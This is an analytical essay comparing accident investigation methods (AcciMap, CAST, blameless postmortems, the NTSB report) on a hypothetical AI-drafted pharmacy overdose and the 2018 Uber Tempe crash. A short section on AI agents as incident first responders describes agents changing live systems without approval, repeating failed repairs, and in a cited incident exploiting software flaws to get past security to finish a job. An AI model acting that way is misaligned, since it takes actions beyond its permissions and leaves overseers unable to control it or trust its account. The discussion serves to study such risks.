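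For example, the regulator's box in the pharmacy map names a missing rule, but nothing in the case shows that its absence contributed to the overdose. The rule could have prevented the overdose only if the vendor had obeyed it, used the corrections to discover that the source note was hidden, and redesigned the screen in time. Without evidence for those steps, the box only fills an empty row, and the analyst should remove it or mark it as a guess.

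Such boxes are more reasonable given Rasmussen and Svedung's purpose, which was to improve systems, not allocate responsibility. Their criterion was therefore "a representative identification of factors sensitive to improvement" rather than a truthful record of the facts. A missing rule may be worth adding even if its absence did not cause this overdose, so it is a mistake to read every factor on the map as a cause.

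Igene's study suggests that analysts can resist the temptation to fill an empty row. Three professionals used Branford's method to map the antibiotic overdose and identified 25 different factors between them. They placed thirteen at the level of people and events, ten in the organisation and only two outside it. Both outside factors concerned software suppliers rather than regulators or lawmakers. But Branford urges analysts to trace causes as far as the organisation, not the government, so the greater concern is that they may have added organisational factors to fill that row. Several of the ten look well founded, including the software's lack of a maximum dose. A fair test of the rows' influence would give analysts the same evidence with and without the labels.

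Empty rows also help, because a blank row above the pharmacist prompts the investigator to keep asking questions. The pressure to fill it is useful as long as the investigator is free to leave it blank.

### Blame at the bottom of the map

HPOG argues that an AcciMap prevents excessive attention to human error because it shows that errors result from other influences. Yet HPOG's guide and Branford's manual both use "operator failed to monitor temperature" as a model entry in their advice on wording, and both list inattention among the factors to consider. An analyst could therefore copy "pharmacist failed to notice" unchanged from the incident form into the bottom of the map.

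The analyses of the antibiotic overdose were similar. All three analysts using Branford's method recorded that the pharmacist ignored the alert, and two mentioned trust between colleagues that led to complacency. Two of the three also included a cause from the upper levels, drawing an arrow from the poor design of the alert screen to the pharmacist's action. In Stanton's AcciMap of the Tempe crash, a box near the bottom reads "Driver watching The Voice", a television programme.

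A box that describes an operator as "inattentive" or as having "ignored" something may be accurate, and leaving it out would hide part of the accident. But both words already contain a judgement, and adding an arrow from "heavy workload" does not remove it. "Approved the order after two minutes without seeing the source note" describes the act and leads the analyst to ask why the note was hidden.

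### Evidence, categories and reviewers

Rules of evidence are the most direct remedy for both problems. An analyst could give a source for every box and arrow, use dashed lines for guesses, and keep working on the map until every human action has an arrow leading into it. These rules would remove the unsupported regulator from the pharmacy map and make the analyst look for causes behind the "inattentive" pharmacist's actions. They would also favour whatever an organisation records, so the map might omit a poorly documented decision by executives but keep the pharmacist's logged approval.

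A taxonomy, meaning a fixed list of factor types, is meant to make maps more consistent. *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap* (2017) evaluates one for outdoor activities, with 14 broad codes and 107 specific factors. Stanton wants a similar scheme for roads so that investigators can combine findings from many collisions. But a category is not evidence that a factor was present, and a list of 107 factors may tempt investigators to fill empty rows. When Igene gave a taxonomy to a second group of three professionals, their agreement on factors was 26 per cent, lower than the first group's 39 per cent. Two of the three still recorded complacency, now under judgement and decision-making.

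Expert review can catch factual mistakes and faulty arrows, but it cannot remove every difference of opinion, because Branford found that some of the variation between analysts' maps came from unavoidable subjective judgement. People who work at the upper levels may be the most useful reviewers of the boxes there. Rasmussen and Svedung used AcciMaps as a "conversation piece" in interviews with decision-makers, and the hospital's executives could explain in such an interview that they had thought the alert was on. That would add some of the explanation CAST provides, though the executives would also have a reason to argue for removing their own box.

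## What does a blameless software postmortem change, and what does it leave out?

Like executives, the pharmacist who approved the overdose has a reason to keep their part in the accident out of a report, but only the pharmacist can explain why approving it seemed safe. Software companies have tried to solve this problem with the blameless postmortem. They promise not to punish staff for what they disclose, and the people who dealt with the incident usually write the report themselves.

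### From safety science to software

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the company's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, traces blameless reviews to healthcare and aviation electronics, where mistakes can be fatal. It also cites a 2012 essay by John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy. Allspaw later reposted the essay, *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, on his blog, Kitchen Soap.

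Allspaw drew on safety researchers such as Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel for the principle of a just culture, which means trying to balance safety with accountability. When people make mistakes, the organisation studies the situation they were in and how they made their decisions, instead of punishing them. In return, Etsy expected its engineers to give a detailed account, help choose the remedies and teach colleagues how to avoid the same error.

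Google formalized the practice by requiring its site reliability engineers, who keep online services running, to write a postmortem after any event that meets criteria agreed in advance, such as data loss or an interruption for users that exceeds a set length. The engineers must assume that everyone involved "had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had".

### What goes into a postmortem

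A Google Maps incident provides an ordinary example. After the company imported a US Census dataset, Indianapolis appeared on the map as "Indianapolis city (balance)", a label meant for statisticians. The Google engineer Ruben Barroso has described the incident twice, first in *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2025) and then in a longer talk with the same title (Barroso, 2026). The original postmortem had the usual parts:

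- Impact, or the harm to users. Cities in six states had the wrong names.
- A timeline. The dataset passed its evaluation, Google published it, and users reported the odd names. Staff corrected some by hand, and engineers rolled back the dataset, restoring the earlier version.
- Causes, which Google calls root causes and many other companies call contributing factors. The evaluation tool could not detect wrong names, and the import policy did not specify how to choose which states to check.
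- What went well and what went wrong. The rollback was quick, but nobody had caught the error before publication, and some of the fixes conflicted.
- Action items, each with an owner who has to carry it out. One was to make the tool flag brackets and other special characters, and another was to check prominent cities.

Some templates also include a section called "where we got lucky". In Google's podcast interview *Courtney Nash on Complex Systems*, Nash, an incident researcher, argues for dropping it. She says that what looks like luck is often somebody's expertise, and that a postmortem should record how that person knew what to do.

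Senior engineers at Google review the draft postmortem to check whether the root cause is "sufficiently deep" and the action plan is appropriate. The authors then share the postmortem as widely as they can.

### Why protection should produce better evidence

Allspaw lists five things that engineers can describe if they are not afraid: what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected, what they had assumed, and how they understood the order of events. Computer logs usually record the first. Much of the rest is what CAST calls the process model, and an investigator can learn it only by asking the engineers.

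Allspaw describes a cycle that starts with punishment. Engineers stop volunteering details, so managers know less about how people really do the work. Hidden weaknesses then stay in place, and more errors follow.

A pharmacist who expects to be disciplined will probably admit to missing the error and say nothing more. A pharmacist who is protected from discipline might add that nobody in the department can see the source notes and that they all believe the dose alert is on. Those two facts would help protect the next patient far more than the admission would.

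The argument is plausible, but Allspaw supports it with reasoning and experience at Etsy, not measurements. Google says its postmortem culture has led to fewer outages, but it also gives no figures. Its best example of protecting engineers from blame is a 2014 staff meeting where an engineer described a release that had taken down a critical service. Thousands of colleagues applauded, and the engineer received two small bonuses. But the engineer had reversed the release within four minutes, so the example is weak evidence of how Google treats someone whose mistake takes all day to fix.

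A hospital would also find the promise harder to keep than Etsy did. Etsy decides whether to discipline its own engineers, but a hospital cannot promise a pharmacist that a licensing body or a court won't take action against them.

### Polite, unpunished or systemic

People use "blameless" to describe the wording of a report, the treatment of the staff involved and the kind of causes its authors look for. An organisation can be blameless in any one of these ways without being blameless in the others.

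Wording is the easiest thing to change. In an example from Google's chapter, an engineer sick of repeated alerts threatens to rewrite a whole system, and the blameless version makes the same proposal politely. Authors can also make a report sound blameless by taking people out of it, so that "the pharmacist approved the draft" becomes "the draft was approved". That hardly protects the pharmacist, whose name is in the log, and it removes the person whose beliefs the report should explain.

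Whether staff are punished depends on what managers do after the postmortem, however it is worded. A hospital could publish a polite report and still dismiss the pharmacist who approved a tenfold overdose. Another could state bluntly that the pharmacist approved the overdose and take no action. Staff at the second hospital would have more reason to speak openly next time, although critics might ask whether anyone had been held accountable.

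A postmortem is systemic only if it explains why people acted as they did. Google Cloud's public report on an outage in June 2025 was blameless in tone but not systemic. It criticised no individual, and said that a software change lacked proper error handling and a feature flag, which is a switch for turning new code on or off. In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), on the blog Surfing Complexity, software engineer Lorin Hochstein objected that such reports commonly list what a company failed to do without explaining why leaving it out made sense at the time.

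In *The Time It Wasn't DNS*, Microsoft's Sean Klein takes a more systemic approach to a 2023 outage of the company's Azure network. He goes beyond "human error" to examine the company's operating procedures and designs that protect engineers from the consequences of a slip.

### The pharmacy overdose, twice

Suppose the hospital replaces its incident form with a postmortem. The table gives two versions and adds that a nurse recognised the signs of an overdose.

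| Part | Blameless only in tone | Changes the design |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | A patient received ten times the intended dose | A patient received ten times the intended dose, and other patients remain exposed to the same risk |
| Timeline | The AI system drafted the order, and the pharmacist approved it | The committee switched off the dose alert, executives cut the second checker, the AI system drafted the order, and the pharmacist approved it |
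| Contributing factors | The error was easy to miss on a busy shift | The screen hid the source note, pharmacists believed the alert was on, and they had two minutes for each order |
| What went well | Staff responded quickly | A nurse recognised the signs of an overdose and knew whom to call |
| Action items and owners | Pharmacy manager: remind staff to check doses | Head of IT: get the vendor to show the source note beside the draft. Safety committee: restore the alert for extreme doses. Chief executive: require a review of the remaining safeguards before anyone removes one |

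The first version contains no harsh words about the pharmacist, but its only remedy is more care, which implies that the pharmacist was not careful enough. It does not explain the approval, and it requires nothing of the people who control the screen, the alert or the staffing.

The second version does as well on the four comparison questions as the CAST report did, and it too ranks no cause first.

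Both versions follow the format. A strict reviewer might send the first one back for more depth, but the template would not have prompted whoever wrote it to ask about the committee or the executives.

### No rows above the team

A postmortem template has headings for harm, events and causes but, unlike an AcciMap, none for managers, regulators or government. The writers usually belong to the teams that ran the service, and they can give action items only to colleagues. Causes above the team or outside the company are therefore easy to omit. In the pharmacy case, the head of IT can only ask the vendor to change the screen.

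Barroso's talks compare the original Google Maps postmortem with a later CAST analysis. The postmortem noted conflicting fixes among the things that went wrong, but its two root causes and its improvement plan concerned only how Google evaluated the data. The CAST analysis also examined how people responded once the wrong names were on the map. Engineers had delayed the rollback because they did not know how large the problem was and thought a rollback was unnecessary. The division of responsibility between them and the team that imported datasets was also unclear.

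The postmortem listed "quick rollback" as a success, but only the CAST analysis examined why the engineers had waited to start it. Both accounts could be right if the rollback was quick once they started.

It also explained why the import policy was weak. Earlier datasets had been uniform across states, and Google had never imported city names from the census before. Past postmortems had given programme managers only cursory feedback about breaches of the policy. The growth of the datasets had also weakened the controls meant to catch errors.

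Barroso advocates CAST, and the analysis came after the postmortem had established the basic facts. His summary unfairly calls ordinary root cause analysis "technical only", since the postmortem identified a gap in policy. The CAST diagram also stops at Google's boundary, showing the US Census only as a source of data.

A postmortem also has no model of control. Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss of Google explain why that matters in an article for USENIX, a computing association. Google used software to automatically reduce the computing resources reserved for services that seemed not to need them. In 2021 the software received wrong figures for one critical service and calculated a reduction that would leave it with too few resources. The system delayed the change for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it notified nobody. When the reduction took effect, it caused a major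 outage.

Falzone and Sloss describe a system that was in a dangerous state for weeks, with no feedback to the people who could have corrected it. A postmortem author could instead list the wrong figures and the missing notice as two faults. Falzone and Sloss complain that Google's postmortems are full of sentences attributing an outage to a bug combined with insufficient rate limits. The model case study in another Google chapter, *Postmortem Culture*, has almost exactly that sentence.

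Google still uses postmortems. According to the summary of Barroso's 2026 talk, it has also used CAST on major incidents for the past three years. The second edition of its book, *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026), has a chapter on safety engineering for outages in which no single component fails.

### The dispute over "root cause"

Some software engineers want to ban the phrase "root cause". In *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), on Kitchen Soap, Allspaw argues that engineers want a single root cause because fixing it would seem to prevent the next outage. They also tend to choose a human action as that cause. His title describes the alternative, in which an outage needs several conditions and none is enough alone.

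Nash (2022) writes in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* that a root cause is an artificial stopping point and can lead to blame. Falzone and Sloss ask whether an outage begins when the servers go offline, when somebody changes a limit, when somebody introduces the bug, or when the company first automates the task.

The argument often concerns the "five whys", a technique that Atlassian's *In defense of 5 whys* traces to Toyota's founder, Sakichi Toyoda, in the 1930s. Investigators ask why a problem happened, then ask why about each answer until they reach a root cause. Atlassian, which sells incident management software, suggests that critics may be discarding something useful. Allspaw would rather ask "how", as the title of *The Infinite Hows* (2014) indicates.

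The pharmacy case supports both sides. An investigator who asks why the patient received an overdose learns that the pharmacist approved it. Asking why the pharmacist approved it reveals that he or she did not see that the dose was wrong, and asking why again reveals that the screen hid the source note. These three questions lead past the pharmacist to a cause worth fixing, with very little effort. But they would never reach the disabled alert or the missing checker, which belong to separate chains of causes.

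The most developed defence comes from de Vesine (2022), in *Principled Identification of "Root Causes" Using Techniques from Safety Engineering*. De Vesine agrees that engineers often choose root causes arbitrarily and then chase one trigger after another, and proposes separating the system from its environment and designing the system to behave safely in any reasonable conditions, including the worst. In the hospital example, a bad draft from the AI system would be an expected condition, and the root cause would be the lack of a check that could catch it.

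This improves on guessing, but the result depends on where the investigator draws the system's boundary. If the investigator treats the vendor's screen as part of the environment, the hospital must work around it, whereas somebody must redesign it if it counts as part of the system.

Hochstein, a critic of root cause analysis, accepts the phrase "root cause" while an outage is under way. In *Making peace with "root cause" during anomaly response* (2020), he says that engineers then use "we don't know the root cause" to tell each other that they do not yet understand the failure. He still opposes the phrase in the investigation afterwards, where the title of *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025) suggests he wants a different kind of explanation.

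Much of the disagreement comes from using one phrase both for what to fix first and for what explains the accident. De Vesine offers a way for a team with limited time to decide what to fix first, but the critics are right that this choice does not explain the accident. An author could avoid the confusion by listing the contributing factors and then stating which to fix first and why.

### What companies publish

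The largest collection of software incident reports is the VOID, originally the Verica Open Incident Database, which Nash helped to found. By late 2022 it held almost 10,000 public reports from 613 organisations (Nash, 2022, *Rethinking Reliability*). The reports range from social media posts to full postmortems.

Most incident reports offer little analysis. In the VOID's 2021 report, only a quarter of incident reports identified a root cause and fewer than 1 per cent examined a near miss, according to ITOps Times. The VOID's summary of its 2022 findings said root cause analysis was in decline, because the number of reports using it had not kept pace with the growth of the database. The VOID saw large companies moving to deeper analysis, but the database may simply have gained many brief entries with no analysis. Nash had severity data for about 7,000 incidents from status pages, where companies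 post short notices to customers.

The VOID's 2024 study, *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024), is more relevant to overseers. The researchers searched more than 10,000 reports for terms such as "automated", "load balancing" and "self-healing", found 459, and analysed 189 of them. They coded whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped to solve it, and whether people had to step in. They also noted when a company's action items involved automation.

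People had to intervene to resolve 75 per cent of the incidents. Automation often played several roles in the same incident and sometimes made it worse. The VOID (2024) gives the example of retry storms, in which programs that cannot reach a service keep trying and overload it. Automation could also block access to the logs that engineers needed.

The 75 per cent figure is evidence that people are still usually needed to end an incident once it becomes public. It does not show that automation fails three times out of four, because the sample leaves out most of automation's successes. When automation quietly fixes a problem, the company has no incident to report.

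### When the first responder is an AI agent

AI agents may soon handle many incidents before any person sees them. The software developer Boris Tane proposes putting agents on call as first responders and giving them a tool to call a human when they encounter something new. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects some teams to do this and the agents to succeed in many cases.

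Hochstein worries about complex incidents in which an agent does not ask for help. To be useful, the agent needs permission to change live systems without approval. It may try a repair that makes the outage worse, then try again. The people who step in must understand both the original fault and everything the agent has done since, and they may have to fight an agent that keeps repeating a failed repair. Reed likewise warns in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2* that relying too heavily on AI can double recovery times and erode the skills people need when they intervene.

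Hochstein thinks better models will not necessarily make such incidents easier to understand. Engineers can usually predict how a colleague will approach a task, but agents in a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, pursued their goals in ways a person would not. Hochstein compares them to a colleague who exploits unknown software flaws to get past the company's own security and finish a job, which anyone would call unreasonable.

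Blameless postmortems rely on people speaking freely once they have no punishment to fear. A promise of immunity gives no assurance that an AI agent's account is candid, so investigators would have to reconstruct its actions from logs. They would still need to ask the engineers what they expected the agent to do and why they allowed it to act alone.

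## Did systemic methods change the findings on the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe?

Investigators of the fatal Tempe crash had the kinds of evidence they would need after an AI agent's failure: logs of what the software did, and engineers who could explain what they had expected of it. They also had video of the person overseeing the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) spent 20 months on the case before publishing *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and apparently did not use AcciMap or CAST. Neville Stanton, a professor of human factors engineering, applied both methods and six others to the crash, working from press coverage and a short preliminary report.

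### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. An experimental automated driving system, installed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, was driving a Volvo sport utility vehicle toward her at about 45 mph. The overseer, whom the NTSB calls the vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat.

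The NTSB reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and its cabin video:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected an unknown object, and the system treated it as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
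| 2.6 | The classification changed to bicycle |
| 1.5 | The classification changed to unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The classification changed back to bicycle, now fully in the car's path, and the system held back its brakes for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | The system sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |
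| 0.02 | The operator turned the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from the object's type and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore repeatedly treated someone walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. The software also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

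The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains why the car did not brake hard. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres, so when the system detected an emergency, it waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this pause began. After the pause, it could brake firmly only if it could avoid the collision altogether within its braking limit. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. The report describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in such emergencies.

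The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was on. According to both companies, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably a little optimistic. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and a standard car either missed the dummy or slowed down considerably.

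Uber resolved the conflict between the two systems before it resumed testing in December 2018. It changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority. Volvo's system now stays on.

### The operator and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on an earlier lap, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her record unusual events, but the tablet's records showed no activity at the time.

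An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which the NTSB thought was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator had a steering wheel, brakes, at least three weeks of training and a clear view of a lit street. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue, and a police expert saw no reason to test her for drugs. Unlike the pharmacist in the invented case, she could have seen the danger by looking.

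Uber had made it easier for an operator to look away from the road. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one in the driver's seat who watched the road and one beside them who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a simpler tablet and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator had more to do and no colleague who might object to them using a phone.

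Uber's supervisors could check on operators through cabin cameras, but they rarely watched the videos, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine, but it seems to have treated these as disciplinary cases rather than as a sign of a problem with the job itself. During the same period, it removed the second operator from its cars. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked video of the operator in the Tempe crash beforehand, and Uber had given her a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

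The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes how Uber communicated its rules and managed safety. Posters beside the drivers' lounge prohibited phones in the left seat. The operator had signed a general agreement to follow company policies, but not a separate phone policy. Uber's test group had a technical safety team, but no formal safety plan and nobody whose only job was road-testing safety. The head of operations, who had no safety management experience, also acted as safety manager.

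### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB gave the probable cause as "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed five contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks.
- Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators.
- Uber's lack of adequate measures against automation complacency.
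- The impaired pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. Tests had found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.
- The Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

The board attributed the three factors at Uber to the company's inadequate safety culture.

This summary of the probable cause and contributing factors includes Uber's poor risk assessment but not the fact that its software held back the brakes. It omits the discarded tracking history, the one-second pause, the disabled Volvo braking and the missing second operator, all of which appear in the analysis. The board's 19 formal findings cover the last two, as well as the system's inability to predict Herzberg's path. The board also found that ruling out hard braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk, but no finding mentions the one-second pause or the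 discarded tracking history.

The board made six recommendations:

| Addressee | What the board asked for |
|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator | Require anyone testing an automated driving system on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment |
| NHTSA | Evaluate these assessments, including whether developers monitor their operators adequately |
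| State of Arizona | Require developers to apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing crash risks and inattentive operators |
| State of Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt both of Arizona's measures |
| Uber's Advanced Technologies Group | Finish introducing a safety management system |

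None of the recommendations is addressed to the operator. Three mention operators' attention, but they make regulators or developers responsible for managing it. Only one recommendation is addressed to Uber, but the company had already put a second operator back in each car, kept Volvo's braking on, and installed cameras that sound a chime when an operator looks away for several seconds.

### Why did the operator come first?

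The board ranked the human cause first, but the evidence did not require that order, because changing any one of at least three conditions could have prevented the crash. An attentive operator would probably have prevented it, and Volvo's braking system would have done so in most of the simulated cases. Uber also simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Both simulations came from companies with an interest in the result.

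One defence of listing the operator first is that everybody expects an experimental system to make mistakes, and Uber employed the operator to catch them. But that reasoning would put the overseer first whenever any experimental system failed and the overseer missed the failure. Robert Sumwalt was chairman of the board when it adopted the Tempe report. He had earlier objected when a draft on the Frisco helicopter crash listed the pilot's actions first.

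The board did try to explain the operator's behaviour. It called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and cited research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when a system rarely fails. It also found that Uber's safety culture had contributed to her distraction. Bruce Landsberg, the vice chairman, asked in a separate statement why anyone would behave this way, and pointed out that she had completed the same route 73 times. He also used "automation complacency" to describe Uber's decision to remove the second operator, which he thought the company made because testing was going so well.

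This is a better explanation than the label alone, but it is incomplete. Streaming began at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. If complacency was the reason, it must have developed on earlier trips, and nobody had checked the videos of those trips. The operator denied watching the show, so investigators never learned from her why she thought it was safe.

### Stanton's AcciMap

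Stanton wrote his study for the RAC Foundation, a British transport research charity that was trying out new ways to investigate road collisions. The study appeared in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB's final report. He wanted to choose a method, and used the Tempe crash as a common example to compare the candidates.

The AcciMap has eight levels, two more than Rasmussen's original scheme. This table gives examples from each level and the number of recommendations that Stanton drew from it:

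| Level | Examples from the AcciMap | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| International influences | No international technical standard | 2 |
| National committees | No technical standards from SAE, an association of automotive engineers | 2 |
| Federal and state government | The law allowed testing on public roads, and Arizona's governor encouraged it | 3 |
| Regulators | California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars | 3 |
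| Company management and local government | Uber moved its testing programme to Arizona | 5 |
| Technical and operational management | Engineers disabled Volvo's braking, and drivers worked eight-hour shifts alone | 4 |
| Driving processes | The driver watched a television show, and the pedestrian crossed away from the crossing | 1 |
| Equipment and environment | A brick path across the central reservation looked like a crossing, and the signs forbidding it were small and unlit | 1 |

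The upper levels show how Uber came to test in Tempe. California had demanded permits for the cars. Uber argued that it did not need them because a driver was present, and the state revoked the cars' registrations. Arizona's governor then invited the company to test there, probably hoping for economic growth. Uber was also competing to release the first fully autonomous vehicle. The NTSB report compares the two states' rules but does not mention the dispute with California.

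In a journal version of the study, Stanton and three co-authors count 19 people, organisations and objects that could have influenced the crash, and map 39 decisions, actions and events that led to it. Only five of the 39 boxes on the map begin with the word "driver". The other 34 draw attention away from the driver but do little to explain her behaviour. The boxes that come closest to explaining it are one about working alone on eight-hour shifts and another about having to monitor Uber's display.

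Several boxes were wrong or misleading. According to Stanton, the car's computer called for emergency braking, but the brakes did not respond because Uber's engineers had disabled Volvo's system. But Uber's own system could brake, and its designers had programmed it to wait. Stanton also described the road as unlit, whereas the NTSB found that five of the six nearby street lights were working when police arrived. Stanton listed an absence of SAE standards, but SAE had published guidelines for road testing in 2015, with advice on training and supervising operators.

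Stanton warned that the facts might change as the investigation progressed, but argued that this was unlikely to affect the comparison of methods. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare what each diagram can represent. But changes to the facts are a serious problem for anyone using the AcciMap as an account of the crash, because a wrong fact in one box can also undermine the arrows connected to it.

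The AcciMap omits some of the most useful facts about the operator's situation. It shows one driver working alone but not that there had once been two, and it leaves out the unwatched cabin video and the 18 operators whom Uber had caught with phones. These facts came from company records and interviews, so an analyst relying on newspapers would have struggled to find them with any method.

### What CAST and the other methods showed

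Stanton's CAST analysis identifies mostly the same problems as the AcciMap but describes each as a flaw in control. Volvo allowed Uber to disable its safety system. Governments had no regulations on risk assessment for automated vehicle tests. Uber's training did not prevent drivers from using phones or engineers from switching off the brakes. The analysis also lists as a flaw that the police had not detected and arrested Herzberg for being under the influence of drugs. Nothing in the study indicates that they had an opportunity to do so, and the entry looks like an attempt to find a failure for every organization in the diagram.

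Stanton concluded that the failures were mainly in control rather than feedback. However, the NTSB's later evidence points to at least one important feedback failure, since Uber hardly used the cabin cameras, which were a feedback path from operators to supervisors.

The analysis is also a weak test of CAST because it omits the part of the method that would have helped most. Stanton's own description of CAST has two stages, a control structure and then a closer look at key people, but the study presents only the first. For the driver, it lists a missing control action, "no braking", and does not examine what she believed about the car or why looking away made sense to her.

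The three older methods produced narrower accounts:

- **Fault Tree Analysis** works backwards from the collision through the conditions that were needed to produce it. Stanton's tree has three main branches: the pedestrian crossed in the wrong place, the automatic brakes did not activate, and the driver intervened too late.
- **Bow-Tie** puts a hazardous event in the middle, with threats and defences on the left and possible recoveries and consequences on the right. The event was the failure to detect the pedestrian. The six threats included her intoxication, the disabled Volvo system and the driver's phone, and none of the defences against them worked.
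- **STEP** (Sequential Timed Event Plotting) gives each person or object a row on a timeline. It begins with the driver taking the car out of the garage and ends just after the crash, so it shows the order of events clearly but leaves out managers and regulators.

The fault tree unexpectedly explains the driver's actions a little better than the AcciMap does. It lists eight-hour shifts, being alone in the car and complacency about the system's reliability as causes of the driver watching the show. The tree joins these with an "AND" gate, which means that all three were necessary. But Stanton suggests them only as possible reasons, and press reports could not have established that all three were necessary.

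The remaining methods gave more mixed results, none of which went beyond what the press had already reported. HFACS (Human Factors Analysis and Classification Scheme), which sorts failures into fixed categories, listed watching the television show as a "routine violation" but also listed two failures by Uber, giving one driver too many tasks and not identifying risky behaviour. Two network-based methods, FRAM and EAST, mapped the tasks and information that had gone wrong. In the FRAM diagram, 7 of 13 functions did not work as expected, including the driver's monitoring of the road.

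### Twenty-one recommendations

The AcciMap table lists 21 recommendations. Only one plainly concerns the operator's own conduct, which says that drivers should put phones and similar devices in the glovebox before setting off. Another says that one driver should watch the road at all times and that the two drivers should swap tasks regularly, but this depends on managers providing a second driver.

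The total overstates the number of distinct ideas, because the ten recommendations at the top four levels cover five subjects, each listed twice. For example, international bodies and national committees should both develop standards for vehicle automation, and governments should pass laws on road testing that regulators then enforce. Dividing the system into levels seems to have produced more recommendations, just as empty rows can lead analysts to list more causes.

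The recommendations at the lower levels are more practical. Stanton recommended analysing the driver's workload, sharing the work between two drivers, leaving built-in safety systems on and fencing off places where pedestrians might wrongly cross. Uber had restored the second operator and Volvo's braking before the study appeared. The city of Tempe also replaced the brick path with rocks after the crash. The engineers and planners evidently thought of these changes without an AcciMap, but the overlap suggests that Stanton's recommendations were sensible.

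The NTSB made fewer recommendations, but it addressed each one to a named organisation and asked for something an outsider could check. For example, an outsider can check whether Arizona requires an application with a plan for inattentive operators. "Develop new laws on vehicle automation" gives a legislator much less guidance. Stanton offered his list as examples of what could be developed, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished set of proposals.

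### How reliable are the ratings?

Stanton based his recommendation of AcciMap on ratings he made with two other human factors researchers, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker. Only AcciMap and CAST covered every level of the system, and AcciMap met six of seven principles of accident causation, more than any other method. The raters gave Fault Tree Analysis a high score, AcciMap a medium score and CAST no score for evidence of reliability, meaning whether different analysts reach similar results.

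The study had only three raters, and they were not independent of it. Stanton acknowledges that the authors judged the practical criteria from their own expertise and experience of applying the methods. Salmon and Stanton had each led earlier comparisons that also favoured AcciMap. The seven principles came from Rasmussen, who invented AcciMap, so its good score on them was unsurprising, as Stanton admits.

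However, the three raters recommended a rival method over one they had worked on themselves. Stanton helped to create the version of EAST in the comparison, and all three had written a book about EAST.

A bigger limitation is that the ratings measure features of the methods, such as coverage and ease of use, but not how accurately each method explains a crash. The NTSB's final report would have allowed a check on accuracy, but it came out after the RAC Foundation study. The eight analyses also drew on the same small set of facts, so they cannot show which method would lead investigators to gather better evidence.

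### The two analyses compared

The four comparison questions give these results:

| Question | NTSB report | Stanton's AcciMap |
|---|---|---|
| Which causes are listed? | The operator's distraction, Uber's software, staffing and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing, and weak state and federal oversight | 39 decisions, actions and events on eight levels, including commercial competition and missing standards |
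| Is the overseer's conduct explained? | Partly, through complacency, the loss of the second operator and the lack of checks | Barely, through solitary eight-hour shifts and the need to monitor a display |
| Which cause is ranked first? | The operator's failure to monitor the road and the system | None |
| Who is told to act? | NHTSA, Arizona, the association of vehicle administrators and Uber | Standards bodies, governments, regulators, Uber, city planners and drivers |

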